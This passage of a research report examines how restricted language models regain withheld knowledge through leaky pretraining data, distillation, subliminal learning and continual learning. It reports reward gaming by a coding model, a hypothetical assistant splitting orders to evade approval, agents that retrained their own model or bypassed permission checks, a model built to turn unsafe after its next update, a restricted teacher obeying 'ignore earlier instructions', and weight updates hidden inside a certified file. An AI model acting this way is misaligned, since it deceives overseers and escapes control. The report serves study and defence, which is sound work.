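Underwood and colleagues report more mixed results. They wrote 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930 and asked models to answer as writers of a particular time and background. Before instruction tuning, talkie's answers read as if they came from about 30 years after the target date, and afterwards from about 13 years after it. Its score for resembling human prose of the period stayed at about 32 out of 100. But its accuracy on questions of knowledge and inference fell from 44.0% to 25.1% when they compared the probabilities talkie assigned to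 the period's own answers and to wrong or anachronistic ones. Instruction tuning therefore made talkie better at following directions about the past but made its probabilities a worse guide to what people then would have written.

### Leaks from misdated books

The leaks that Luo and colleagues could trace came from pretraining, not from the instruction data. They had filtered a large library collection by each item's main date, which is the year of printing for a book but can be the year the series began for a periodical. As a result, later volumes of old series passed the filter.

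For example, TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918. The likely source was a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a late volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

The first case is more worrying for a provider. A developer withholding politics from an engineering model would probably keep a survey of mineral resources, since it is useful technical text. But a survey has to list the country each deposit is in, so it may mention in passing that one state has replaced another.

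A low score on the event test also doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. Levine and colleagues found that talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list some of his laws, and give some details about the United Nations. In one of Luo and colleagues' earlier runs, talkie correctly dated the New Deal to 1933, but in the final run its strict score for later events was 0.0%.

### What a test of famous events misses

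Most institutional knowledge has no recorded date. For example, no encyclopedia records when a firm's buyers began collecting three quotes before placing an order, and a model can follow that practice without being able to date it. Luo and colleagues warn that their test would also miss modern social values, because finding them requires prompting a model with particular situations and judging what it writes.

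Underwood and colleagues try to measure something of this kind. One of their questions is how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have judged the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to the rise of Western education in India. The historian's own answer was that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote about the subject. A wrong option, taken from an 1882 colonial report, gives Macaulay most of the credit. Neither answer contains a fact from after 1930, so a test of knowledge about later events could not distinguish them.

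Background assumptions matter for restricted models too. An assistant that can't define a purchase order might still act as if someone must authorise spending, that authorisation can be avoided, and a supplier will wait 30 days for payment. Those assumptions would help it act inside a company more than the date of any law would.

### What a support ticket would teach

The manufacturer's tickets might include one like this invented example: "Line 3 is down. Keller can deliver the bearings on Thursday if we order today. Split it into two orders so we don't have to wait for the treasurer." A technician wrote it to get a machine running, but it also shows that the treasurer controls orders above a certain size and that staff split orders to avoid this control when they are in a hurry. A comment in the control software might read "Do not store operator names here, the works council objected."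 A model could learn from it that employees have representatives who can block a design.

A single mention would have little effect. But suppose the company has 20,000 tickets and one in a hundred mentions the treasurer's signature. Two passes over the data would show the model 400 mentions in 200 different wordings. Judging by the experiments on invented facts, that is enough repetition to have a large effect, and the wording already varies without a synthetic data generator. If the training loss covers only the answers, the model will learn mainly from the replies that support staff wrote.

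The historical models' low leakage rates are therefore weak evidence about tickets. Their developers used instruction data mostly unrelated to the missing years, whereas the manufacturer's documents come from inside an institution. The Wikipedia articles that O'Brien and colleagues used were similarly remote from the subject missing in their study.

Lexical grounding would help with only part of this problem. It stops a writer from adding knowledge that isn't in the source, but here the source itself contains the withheld knowledge. If the manufacturer asked an unrestricted model to turn its tickets into questions and answers, grounding would keep that model from adding background knowledge of its own. It wouldn't stop traits from passing from one model to another through data with no visible connection to those traits.

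He and colleagues screened for modern content, and a similar screen could look for institutional content. But a date is a fairly clear criterion, and even with it they had to reject every doubtful case. In a ticket about a broken machine, the supplier, the delivery date and the approval are often part of the repair. A strict screen would remove many of the tickets the manufacturer most wanted the assistant to learn from, while a loose one would leave in references to the treasurer.

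## What does a restricted model pick up from an unrestricted teacher?

A restricted model distilled from an unrestricted teacher can pick up withheld knowledge from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher gives to words that never appear in the text. The teacher's outputs can also carry faint traces of its weights, which change the student even when the training data is unrelated to the withheld subject. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

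For institutional knowledge, the biggest risk is the content of the teacher's text. Subliminal learning has passed on preferences and parts of some skills, but nobody has shown it passing on a body of facts.

### Facts in the teacher's text

Suppose the manufacturer asks an unrestricted teacher model to rewrite its handbook as training text for the engineering assistant. For the rule about the treasurer's signature, the teacher might write, "The treasurer signs large orders so that a buyer can't favour a supplier in return for a bribe." The handbook doesn't mention bribes. The teacher added this explanation from its own training, and the assistant can learn from it why companies separate buying from approving.

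Even rare additions such as these can have an effect. At 350 times its original length, the rewritten handbook would contain about 150,000 passages of 300 tokens each. If one passage in a hundred mentions bribery, the assistant would be trained on the idea 1,500 times. In the experiments on invented facts, accuracy levelled off at around 1,000 exposures.

A teacher can also pass on documents it has memorized. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher can reproduce its training data, any student trained on its outputs is exposed to that data too. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured how much text students inherit word for word. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages, then distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student using the same passages.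 They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given the first 50 tokens, produced exactly the next 50.

The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that a small model trained without a teacher had not. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities memorized 18 of them, or about 0.9%. Students trained on text the teacher had generated memorized 2.7 times as many. These numbers are low, but they cover only exact wording, and an assistant can apply a rule about signatures without being able to recite the page it came from.

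### What the probabilities reveal

In logit distillation, a teacher can pass on a fact without writing it down. At each position in the text, the loss compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's:

L = T² · Σᵥ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. P(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and Q(v) is the student's. The loss is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every token. A temperature T above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more.

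Suppose the training text contains the sentence "A firm that cannot pay its debts may file for an extension." After "for", the unrestricted teacher gives "bankruptcy" a probability of 0.6 and the restricted student gives it 0.02. With T = 1, that word adds 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.02), or about 2.0, to the loss. Training therefore makes the student more likely to predict "bankruptcy", although the word is not in the text.

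*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) showed early on that a student model can learn from its teacher to recognize a handwritten digit it has never seen. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training data, but the student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 996 after they corrected its bias against that digit. It had learned about threes from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

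Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested something closer to arbitrary facts. They trained a GPT-2 teacher to match 6,000 sequences of random numbers with labels drawn at random from 1,000 possibilities, so there was no pattern to discover. A student then learned from the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences and was tested on the rest. Guessing would get 0.1% of those right, but a student that had seen 20% of the sequences got 21% of the rest right, and one that had seen 80% got 65%.

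Their setup made leakage easy because the student's training questions had the same form as the test questions, and the student received the teacher's scores for all 1,000 labels. A teacher's probabilities on text about bearings would reveal much less about insolvency. Changing the temperature is not a simple fix, because Behrens and Zdeborová found that raising it leaked more of the held-out facts, while Borkar and colleagues found that raising it reduced verbatim memorization.

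The student can even write the training text. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned a teacher on documents that described bears as people's favourite animal. The student wrote continuations of ordinary passages, the researchers removed any that mentioned bears, and the teacher supplied its probabilities at each position. Their main loss had the same form as the one above, with the two models' roles reversed. The student came to prefer bears. Reusing a few hundred texts many times had about 90% of the effect of using 20,000 texts.

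That training text contained only what the student had written. The signal was in the teacher's probabilities, and much of it came from animal names. The teacher ranked bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as an untuned model did. When Tang, Anand and Paulo removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, much less of the preference passed to the student. A provider could also remove "bankruptcy" from the loss, but not the everyday words that contract law shares with engineering.

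### How a list of numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes their main experiment. Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, and the student developed the same preference. The effect also occurs with computer code and written reasoning.

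It occurred mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation starts from those shared weights. In a simplified version, both models begin with weights θ₀, and the teacher's weights move by a small amount d as it acquires the trait. For any piece of text, let J be the matrix that records how each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

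s = η · JᵀJd

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the two movements together:

s · d = η · ‖Jd‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever the two differ on the text. This holds whatever the text is about. If the student had started from other weights, it would have a different J and the result would no longer follow.

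This argument covers only one small step, and it does not predict how strongly the student will show the trait. Blank and colleagues offer a more concrete account. As a model reads text, it represents each position as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards a trait. Blank and colleagues computed one for each animal by comparing the teacher's activations with and without its prompt:

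v = average over x of [h(trait prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)]

When the vector v was removed from the teacher's activations while it answered requests to continue some numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference. Students did pick it up when v was added to the teacher's activations in place of the prompt. Fine-tuning had shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as v, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference.

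This account explains why some preferences do not pass from teacher to student. Steering the model towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make it prefer them, and students did not learn to prefer them from numbers either. It also explains why transfer between different models is rare, since they represent the same concept with different directions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the numbers mean nothing in themselves but are informative to a student whose weights have the same accidental connections as the teacher's.

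Researchers still disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it grows and then shrinks as the adapter's rank increases, and that it often disappears when the test prompts look different from the training prompts. Blank and colleagues could not produce it with full fine-tuning, but Tang, Anand and Paulo did in a model with 160 million parameters, so it does not depend entirely on adapters.

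### From owls to skills and rules

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a student model could acquire something it had no way of knowing, unlike a liking for owls, which a model can already express if prompted. The researchers built a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a language model, the teacher, on 50,000 examples of the network's behaviour. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday instructions. The researchers removed every response that contained digits or task-related words, and trained the student, a copy of the original model, on the remaining 260,000.

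The teacher had an R² of 0.92 and the student 0.38, where R² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that a model's predictions explain. A linear formula fitted to the correct answers scored 0.27, so the student had learned some of the function's more complicated behaviour. To learn this, the student needed the teacher's 32 highest probabilities at each position. A student trained on the teacher's words alone learned to answer with four numbers but scored 0.00. The effect was weaker for two other random networks.

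Training on the teacher's text alone strengthened a skill the student already had. Before this training, the student counted the letters in a phrase correctly 27.3% of the time. Training it on 11,000 answers unrelated to counting, written by a teacher that was good at counting letters, raised this to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when both models used adapters only on their attention layers. A control student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers scored 26.6%. The best prompt that Dubiński and colleagues tried reached only 29.8%.

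Dubiński and colleagues also found that steering does not fully explain these results. They trained a steering vector directly on the number task, and it scored the same as the student on ordinary test questions, with an R² of 0.39. When they moved the inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector's score dropped to 0.11, while the student's dropped only to 0.29.

Their next experiment is closer to an approval rule because the behavior depends on a condition. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then had it write number sequences. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. A student trained on the numbers alone needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate peaked at 17.0%.

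*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule, in which the teacher refused any request that contained a trigger. Students trained on 3,000 of the teacher's number sequences or written answers learned essentially nothing of the rule. One student trained instead on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary questions refused 85.5% of requests that contained the trigger. A rule that seldom applies has little effect on the teacher's text, so a student needs either the probabilities or a very large amount of text to learn it.

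### Teachers and students of different kinds

A deployer's teacher and student models will often come from different companies. Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass letter counting from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model and failed. The student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. Training the student directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

Tang, Anand and Paulo found that preferences can pass from one model to another, though usually weakly. In thousands of experiments with number sequences, they counted the runs in which a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

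| Teacher and student | Runs that exceeded every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect was much stronger in a few runs. The largest rise between Pythia models that differed in starting weights and data order was 61.1 points. Distillation from probabilities was also more consistent, passing on the preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Shared starting weights therefore make subliminal learning much stronger but are not necessary for it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer across models is possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions, as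 it would in most commercial distillation.

### Has a body of facts ever passed this way?

No published experiment has tested whether a student that lacks a whole body of facts learns them from a teacher's unrelated outputs. Mansurov and colleagues come closest. They trained teachers on questions from two science tests, had the teachers write number sequences, and trained students on 3,000 of those sequences. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the average score of four students rose from 26.25% to 29.42%. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the smallest student's score rose from 50.00% to 56.31%.

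The GPQA result is weak evidence that facts were transferred. Number sequences from a teacher that had not been trained on the test raised the smallest student's score by 2.02 points, compared with 3.54 points for sequences from the teacher that had. The difference is three questions out of 198. Mansurov and colleagues also ran most of their experiments only once.

The ARC result is more convincing, because the control student's score fell to 47.44%, almost nine points below the other student's. But the other student's teacher had trained on different questions from those in the test, so the student cannot have picked up the answers from it. More likely it got better at using science it already partly knew, much as the letter-counting student got better at counting letters. The two Gemma students hardly changed on ARC. Their teacher scored slightly lower after training, so it had no improvement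 to pass on.

Subliminal learning also looks like a very inefficient way to convey facts. The random network in *Beyond Owls* has only 420 weights, and the student only partly learned its behaviour from 260,000 responses that included probabilities. The manufacturer's handbook might contain 4,000 rules and details. A deployer that wants the assistant to know them can put them in the training text.

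The risk also depends on how the provider restricted the model. A filtered model is pretrained separately, so its weights differ from those of an unrestricted teacher, and it may have no clear internal direction for "creditor" or "works council" that training could strengthen. A model restricted by unlearning or refusal training usually began as a copy of an unrestricted model. If that unrestricted model later serves as its teacher, the two are closely related and the student still holds much of the knowledge. The letter-counting result suggests that hidden signals would have the largest effect in this case, but nobody has tested it.

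### Using a teacher that lacks the knowledge

Distillation can also help a provider remove knowledge permanently. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed why unlearning is easy to reverse. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs closely matched the English-only model's on both English and Korean text. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it, because its weights still held knowledge of Korean that its outputs no longer showed.

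A new model with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. In practice a provider has no English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning on the bilingual model and distilled the results into new networks. These students relearned Korean far more slowly than their unlearned teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

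Training a new network from scratch is expensive. Their cheaper method, UNDO, damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the original weights to replace. A higher α makes the removal last longer but requires more training to repair the model. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as hard to reverse as perfect data filtering and used 60–80% as much compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That would be a large advantage when removing institutional knowledge, which is hard to label across trillions of tokens.

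UNDO's results were less impressive on a standard model, Gemma-2-2B. When Lee and colleagues used it to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the model resisted relearning better than after unlearning alone, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled the model on too little text, only 0.015% as much as in its original pretraining.

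A student can learn any unwanted knowledge that still shows in its teacher's outputs. If an unlearned teacher still gives "bankruptcy" a high probability in the right places, its student will learn to do so too. In the arithmetic experiments, the unlearning method that was worst at separating wanted from unwanted skills also gave the weakest results after distillation. Subliminal learning is also a concern, because UNDO's student keeps some of its teacher's weights. Starting the student from random weights should be safer, though the results on different Pythia models suggest that this would not fully prevent the transfer.

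*DUET* (2026) applies the same idea to a teacher restricted only by a prompt telling it to withhold a subject. In a test with questions about Harry Potter, the teacher stopped withholding the subject when a user told it to ignore earlier instructions, but the distilled student continued to withhold it. However, resisting a prompt is much easier than resisting fine-tuning.

### Defences against unwanted transfer

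A provider or deployer can screen the teacher's text before training on it. This helps with facts the teacher states openly, though a strict screen would also discard useful text, as with the support tickets. Dubiński and colleagues also screened the teacher's probabilities, deleting every high-ranking token that their word filter would have removed and rescaling the rest. The student still reached its R² of 0.38, so even this stricter filter did not stop subliminal learning.

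Training on the teacher's text without its probabilities blocks more of the hidden signal. It stopped the random function from transferring and made the French rule much harder to learn. A seller of teacher models could enforce this by not returning probabilities. Returning only the highest few probabilities may not be enough. Behrens and Zdeborová expected that to reduce leakage of memorized facts, but in Tang, Anand and Paulo's experiments, a preference transferred more strongly when they kept only the probabilities of the top 5 to 30 tokens than when they kept them all.

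Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, change the student's training instead. Their method, liminal training, adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

L = L_text + λ(t) · KL(original ‖ student)

L_text is the usual loss on the teacher's text, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The weight λ stays at its full value for the first of three passes over the data, then falls steadily to zero. In the tests, five models learned mathematics from teachers with a favourite animal. With ordinary fine-tuning, the students' probability of naming that animal rose by an average of 3.32 percentage points. With liminal training it rose by 0.85, and the students improved almost as much in mathematics (22.2 points against 23.0). Applying the penalty late in training,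 paraphrasing the data and freezing some of the model's layers all worked less well.

Liminal training would discourage a restricted student from drifting away from the original restricted model early in training. But Yanagisawa and colleagues designed it to let the student learn the intended task. If the training text explains bankruptcy in many ways, the student will probably learn about bankruptcy as part of that task.

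In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the unwanted trait after training. They fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher, then search for a direction in which every run moved the weights by about the same amount. They assume a hidden trait affects every dataset similarly, while useful skills matter more for some tasks than for others. Subtracting that direction removed animal preferences from a 7-billion-parameter model without harming its task performance.

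Institutional knowledge would probably not fit this assumption. A teacher would reveal a lot of it when writing about suppliers and very little when writing control code, so the method would tend to treat it as a useful skill and leave it in. Egan and colleagues criticize earlier defences for requiring the user to know the hidden trait. That requirement matters less here, because the provider knows which subject it withheld and can test the student on it before and after distillation.

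Contracts add little protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have long barred customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models, but these terms protect the teacher's developer, not another company's decision to withhold knowledge from the student. An assistant built for a factory's own engineers may not even count as a competing model. *Extracting alignment data in open models* notes that practitioners already train on the outputs of strong competing models. If the teacher's weights are open, a deployer can compute the probability it assigns to every token on its own machines.

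## What happens to a restriction when a deployed model keeps learning?

A restricted model that passes every test before release can still learn a good deal about procurement over the next year if it keeps training on its own work. Each update might add only a few mentions of an approval rule. Developers still usually train a model and then deploy it "as a static artifact", according to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026). But the software company Cursor already updates a commercial coding model several times a day from its users' reactions, and researchers are testing methods that could add far more knowledge to the weights.

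### Notes are easier to remove than weight updates

Many AI agents seem to learn from use although their weights stay the same. The agent saves a note such as "Orders above €50,000 go to the treasurer," and its software adds the note to later prompts. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), distinguishes such memories, skills and workflows from changes to a model's parameters. An operator can delete such a note like a page in a document store.

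Later training can still put a model's notes into its weights. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds a way round a permission check, saves the method as a reusable skill and earns high scores with it. A model later trained on records of that agent's work may learn the same method. If the manufacturer's assistant uses its note about the treasurer in a thousand sessions and is then trained on the logs, deleting the note no longer removes the knowledge.

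### How Cursor retrains a model on live use

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, which runs on a model called Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains Composer by reinforcement learning on real work:

1. The editor records how users respond to what Composer does.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
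3. It calculates how to change all the model's weights to earn higher rewards.
4. It tests the new version for significant regressions, and releases it if the results are good.

Cursor's cycle takes about five hours, so it could produce up to 1,750 versions a year. Cursor works quickly because training is more reliable when the data comes from the version being trained. For Tab, a model that suggests code as the user types, Cursor has reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step.

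In a comparison on live traffic, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Composer also learned to avoid penalties in ways Cursor hadn't intended. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the rewards in both cases.

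A purchasing assistant could learn something similar. If it is rewarded whenever an order goes through quickly, it may learn that two orders of €30,000 earn more reward than one of €60,000. It could learn to split orders this way without knowing that the company has a treasurer, and a test of its knowledge of company law would not reveal the habit.

Composer learns from many companies at once. If the provider of a restricted model trained it the same way, the model would be rewarded everywhere for practices common to most customers, while the effects of conflicting local rules would partly cancel out. The model would therefore tend to learn general institutional knowledge first. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer tailored to specific organizations, and a purchasing model tailored this way would learn the local rules too.

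### Corrections, self-written lessons and long documents

Instead of training on rewards, a deployer can save its logs for a week or a month and fine-tune the model on the text. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) represents each logged interaction as

d = (x, y, u)

where x is the task, y is the model's response and u is the user's next message. Suppose x is a request for €60,000 worth of bearings, y is an order sent straight to the supplier, and u is "That needed the treasurer's signature." The assistant can correct itself while this message is in its prompt, but it will make the same mistake in the next session unless someone trains on the exchange.

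The paper is mainly concerned with scope. The assistant should learn to involve the treasurer in large orders but not in every order. A developer who succeeds has taught the model a conditional rule about who has authority over what, which is the kind of knowledge the provider withheld.

A model can also write its own training text. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced SEAL, the method that did best at small scale in Tang and colleagues' comparison. It trains a model to write better lessons for itself:

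1. The model reads a passage and lists its implications.
2. The researchers train an adapter on the passage and the list.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers repeat this with several lists for each passage, then train the model to write more like the list that led to the best answers.

Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 32.7% of questions about new passages. Training on a passage alone raised this to 33.5%. Adding the model's own list of the passage's implications to the training data raised it to 39.7%, and adding a list by the much stronger GPT-4.1 instead raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of SEAL, the model's own lists raised it to 47.0%. When the researchers trained the model on 200 passages together, its own lists led to a slightly higher score than GPT-4.1's even before SEAL (41.0% against 39.4%), and SEAL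 raised the score to 43.8%.

Like Tang and colleagues' results with self-written text, this suggests that a deployer may not need an unrestricted teacher. A restricted model might write worse lessons about procurement than Qwen did about general subjects, because it would miss many implications, but nobody has tested this.

SEAL remains a research method, and it is slow. Each trial of a list takes 30 to 45 seconds, so two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage would take four to six hours if run one after another. The trials also need questions with known answers, which Zweiger and colleagues suggest the model could write itself. They also suggest that an agent could eventually update its weights after each interaction. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) went further by letting the model write its own instructions for producing the training text.

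Another approach is to update the weights while the model is still processing its input. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) split a long input into blocks of about 1,000 tokens and take one training step on the next-token loss after each block.

The manufacturer's handbook would trigger roughly 130 such steps. The model can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens, so anything earlier can affect its output only through the changed weights. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each has a fixed layer beside it to protect older knowledge.

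Saka's similar updates, described earlier, taught ordinary models style but not answers. Tandon and colleagues instead choose the model's starting weights W₀ so that the loss is low after the updates. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way benefited from longer inputs as much as one that could look back at every token, and ran 2.7 times faster on 128,000 tokens. But this result concerns text prediction, and the method deliberately compresses its input, so it might keep the gist of the approval rules but lose the €50,000 figure.

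These updates are usually temporary because the next input starts again from W₀, so the method is more like a long prompt than fine-tuning. If an operator saved the weights after the model had read the handbook, the update would become permanent. Researchers are still looking for versions that need less compute, such as the one in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026).

Some weight updates may happen without a human deciding to make them. In September 2026, the security firm Irregular reported in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* that AI agents doing routine software maintenance had retrained and replaced the model they ran on without being told to.

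### How much a reward can teach

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on 5.3 million attempts at problems. Thinking Machines Lab applies its limit of one bit per pass-or-fail reward to this training run. If a token of text also holds one bit, the rewards contained at most as much information as 5.3 million tokens, or about 40 copies of the manufacturer's handbook. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses a figure of about 3 bits per token, which would make the rewards equivalent to even less text.

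Most rewards carry less than a full bit, because the outcome is partly predictable. If a share p of requests succeeds, the average information in one outcome is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is one half and 0.47 bits when p is 0.9. Rewards are especially poor at teaching arbitrary facts. Suppose the company has 200 job titles and the assistant must find out which one approves large orders. A sentence in the handbook can give the answer, but if the assistant can only guess, a rejection rules out one title in 200, which provides less than a hundredth of a bit. A blogger's experiment, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tested this difference in 60 training runs on memorizing a random value, and the results agreed with the theory.

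Yet reinforcement learning often changes a model's behaviour quickly, sometimes within ten training steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, argues that the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task, whereas most of the information in text is irrelevant to it. On this account, a small amount of reward is enough when the model is already close to the right behaviour, but it can't teach a language from scratch or anything else that requires many bits. Text such as the tickets could bring a restricted model close enough for rewards to teach it the rest.

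### A year of tickets and approvals

Suppose the manufacturer updates its assistant every week for a year, and that:

- staff write 4,000 tickets of 300 tokens each, and one in a hundred mentions the treasurer's signature;
- the assistant submits 2,500 purchase requests, and staff approve 90% of them;
- each of the 250 rejections comes with a reason of 20 tokens, and 50 of these cite the treasurer's signature;
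- text contains 1 bit of information per token, and the assistant trains on each piece of text twice.

| Training material | Amount in a year | Most information it can contain | Sightings of the treasurer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 1.2 million tokens | 1.2 million bits | 80 |
| Approvals and rejections, without reasons | 2,500 outcomes | About 1,200 bits | None in words |
| Reasons for rejections | 5,000 tokens | 5,000 bits | 100 |

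The tickets contain about a thousand times as much information as the approvals and rejections, though most of it is about machines. By the earlier estimate, the handbook's rules amount to 40,000 bits, which would take more than 30 years of bare approvals and rejections to supply. But a year of them supplies 1,200 bits, which could pick out about a hundred rules of ten bits each if the assistant happened to try the right behaviour often enough. The reasons staff give are short, but the assistant learns this rule better from them than from all the tickets, because staff state the rule at the moment the assistant breaks it.

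Together, the year's tickets and reasons expose the assistant to the rule 180 times, or three to four times per weekly update. In the experiments on invented facts, accuracy was still rising steeply at 180 exposures and levelled off at 1,000. If the assistant also wrote ten passages about each ticket and reason and trained on those, it would get about 1,800 more exposures over the year. It would pass 300 in the eighth week and 1,000 in the twenty-seventh.

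The real effect would probably be smaller than estimated, because ten passages based on one ticket are less varied than ten tickets, and the model may partly forget between mentions what it learned. But the estimate leaves out mentions that imply the rule without stating it.

### A lapse with no single update at fault

The assistant in this example doesn't learn the rule from any single weekly update. Suppose the provider gives it 100 questions on procurement after every update, and its true score rises by half a percentage point each week. With a score of around 30%, chance moves the result by four or five points, so comparing each version with the previous one would show nothing unusual. But after a year the true score would have risen by 26 points. For this reason, Gong and colleagues recommend assessing the whole sequence of updates as well as each update separately.

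Most of the evidence on gradual erosion concerns refusals. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on one field after another compounds the loss of safety training, and that existing defences deal only with a single round. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmless data, then applied only a quarter of the resulting weight change. The rate of unsafe answers in Korean, as judged by an automated classifier, still rose by 4.0 percentage points, with no detectable drop in the model's score on its own task. The full change raised the rate by 14.1 points in one run, while random changes of the same size had no detectable effect.

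A model can also pass a test because the test doesn't measure how the model would behave after further training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model deliberately trained to behave safely until its next update. One training step on harmless data made it unsafe, and after hundreds of steps it was still much less safe than before the update. An ordinary provider would not build such a model on purpose, so the experiment proves only that tests of a model's answers cannot rule out this failure.

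These results apply most directly to models restricted by refusal training or unlearning, because those models still hold the knowledge. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety after ordinary fine-tuning, assumes an "unintentional adversary" who trains on harmless data and doesn't know what the developer removed. The manufacturer also means no harm, but its data contains the withheld subject. A filtered assistant would therefore lose its restriction roughly as fast as the company writes about its own rules.

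### Updating a model while its certified file stays the same

Continual learning complicates certification because every update normally produces a different file from the one inspectors tested. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), first released in August, describes a method that keeps the original file by using the rounding developers apply to make models smaller. In a 4-bit model, each weight takes one of 16 stored values, multiplied by a scale it shares with its neighbours.

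Suppose the allowed values near one weight are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the file stores 0.20. Anything between 0.15 and 0.25 would round to the same value. Liu and colleagues call this interval a cell, and they let training move the weight only inside it, say to 0.23. Rounding then gives 0.20 again. For a whole matrix of weights, the model computes with

W = Ŵ + M · tanh(s · BAᵀ)

applied to each weight separately. Ŵ holds the stored values, and M holds the distance from each one to the nearer edge of its cell, less a small margin. B and A are thin matrices like those in a LoRA adapter, and s is a fixed number. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no training step can push a weight out of its cell.

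The cells can hold a lot of knowledge. In published Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method wrote in 83–99% of a set of real facts. The models could also combine facts from separate sentences to answer questions that the training text never answered directly. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the released file stayed at 12.2 gigabytes, and the update was a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes.

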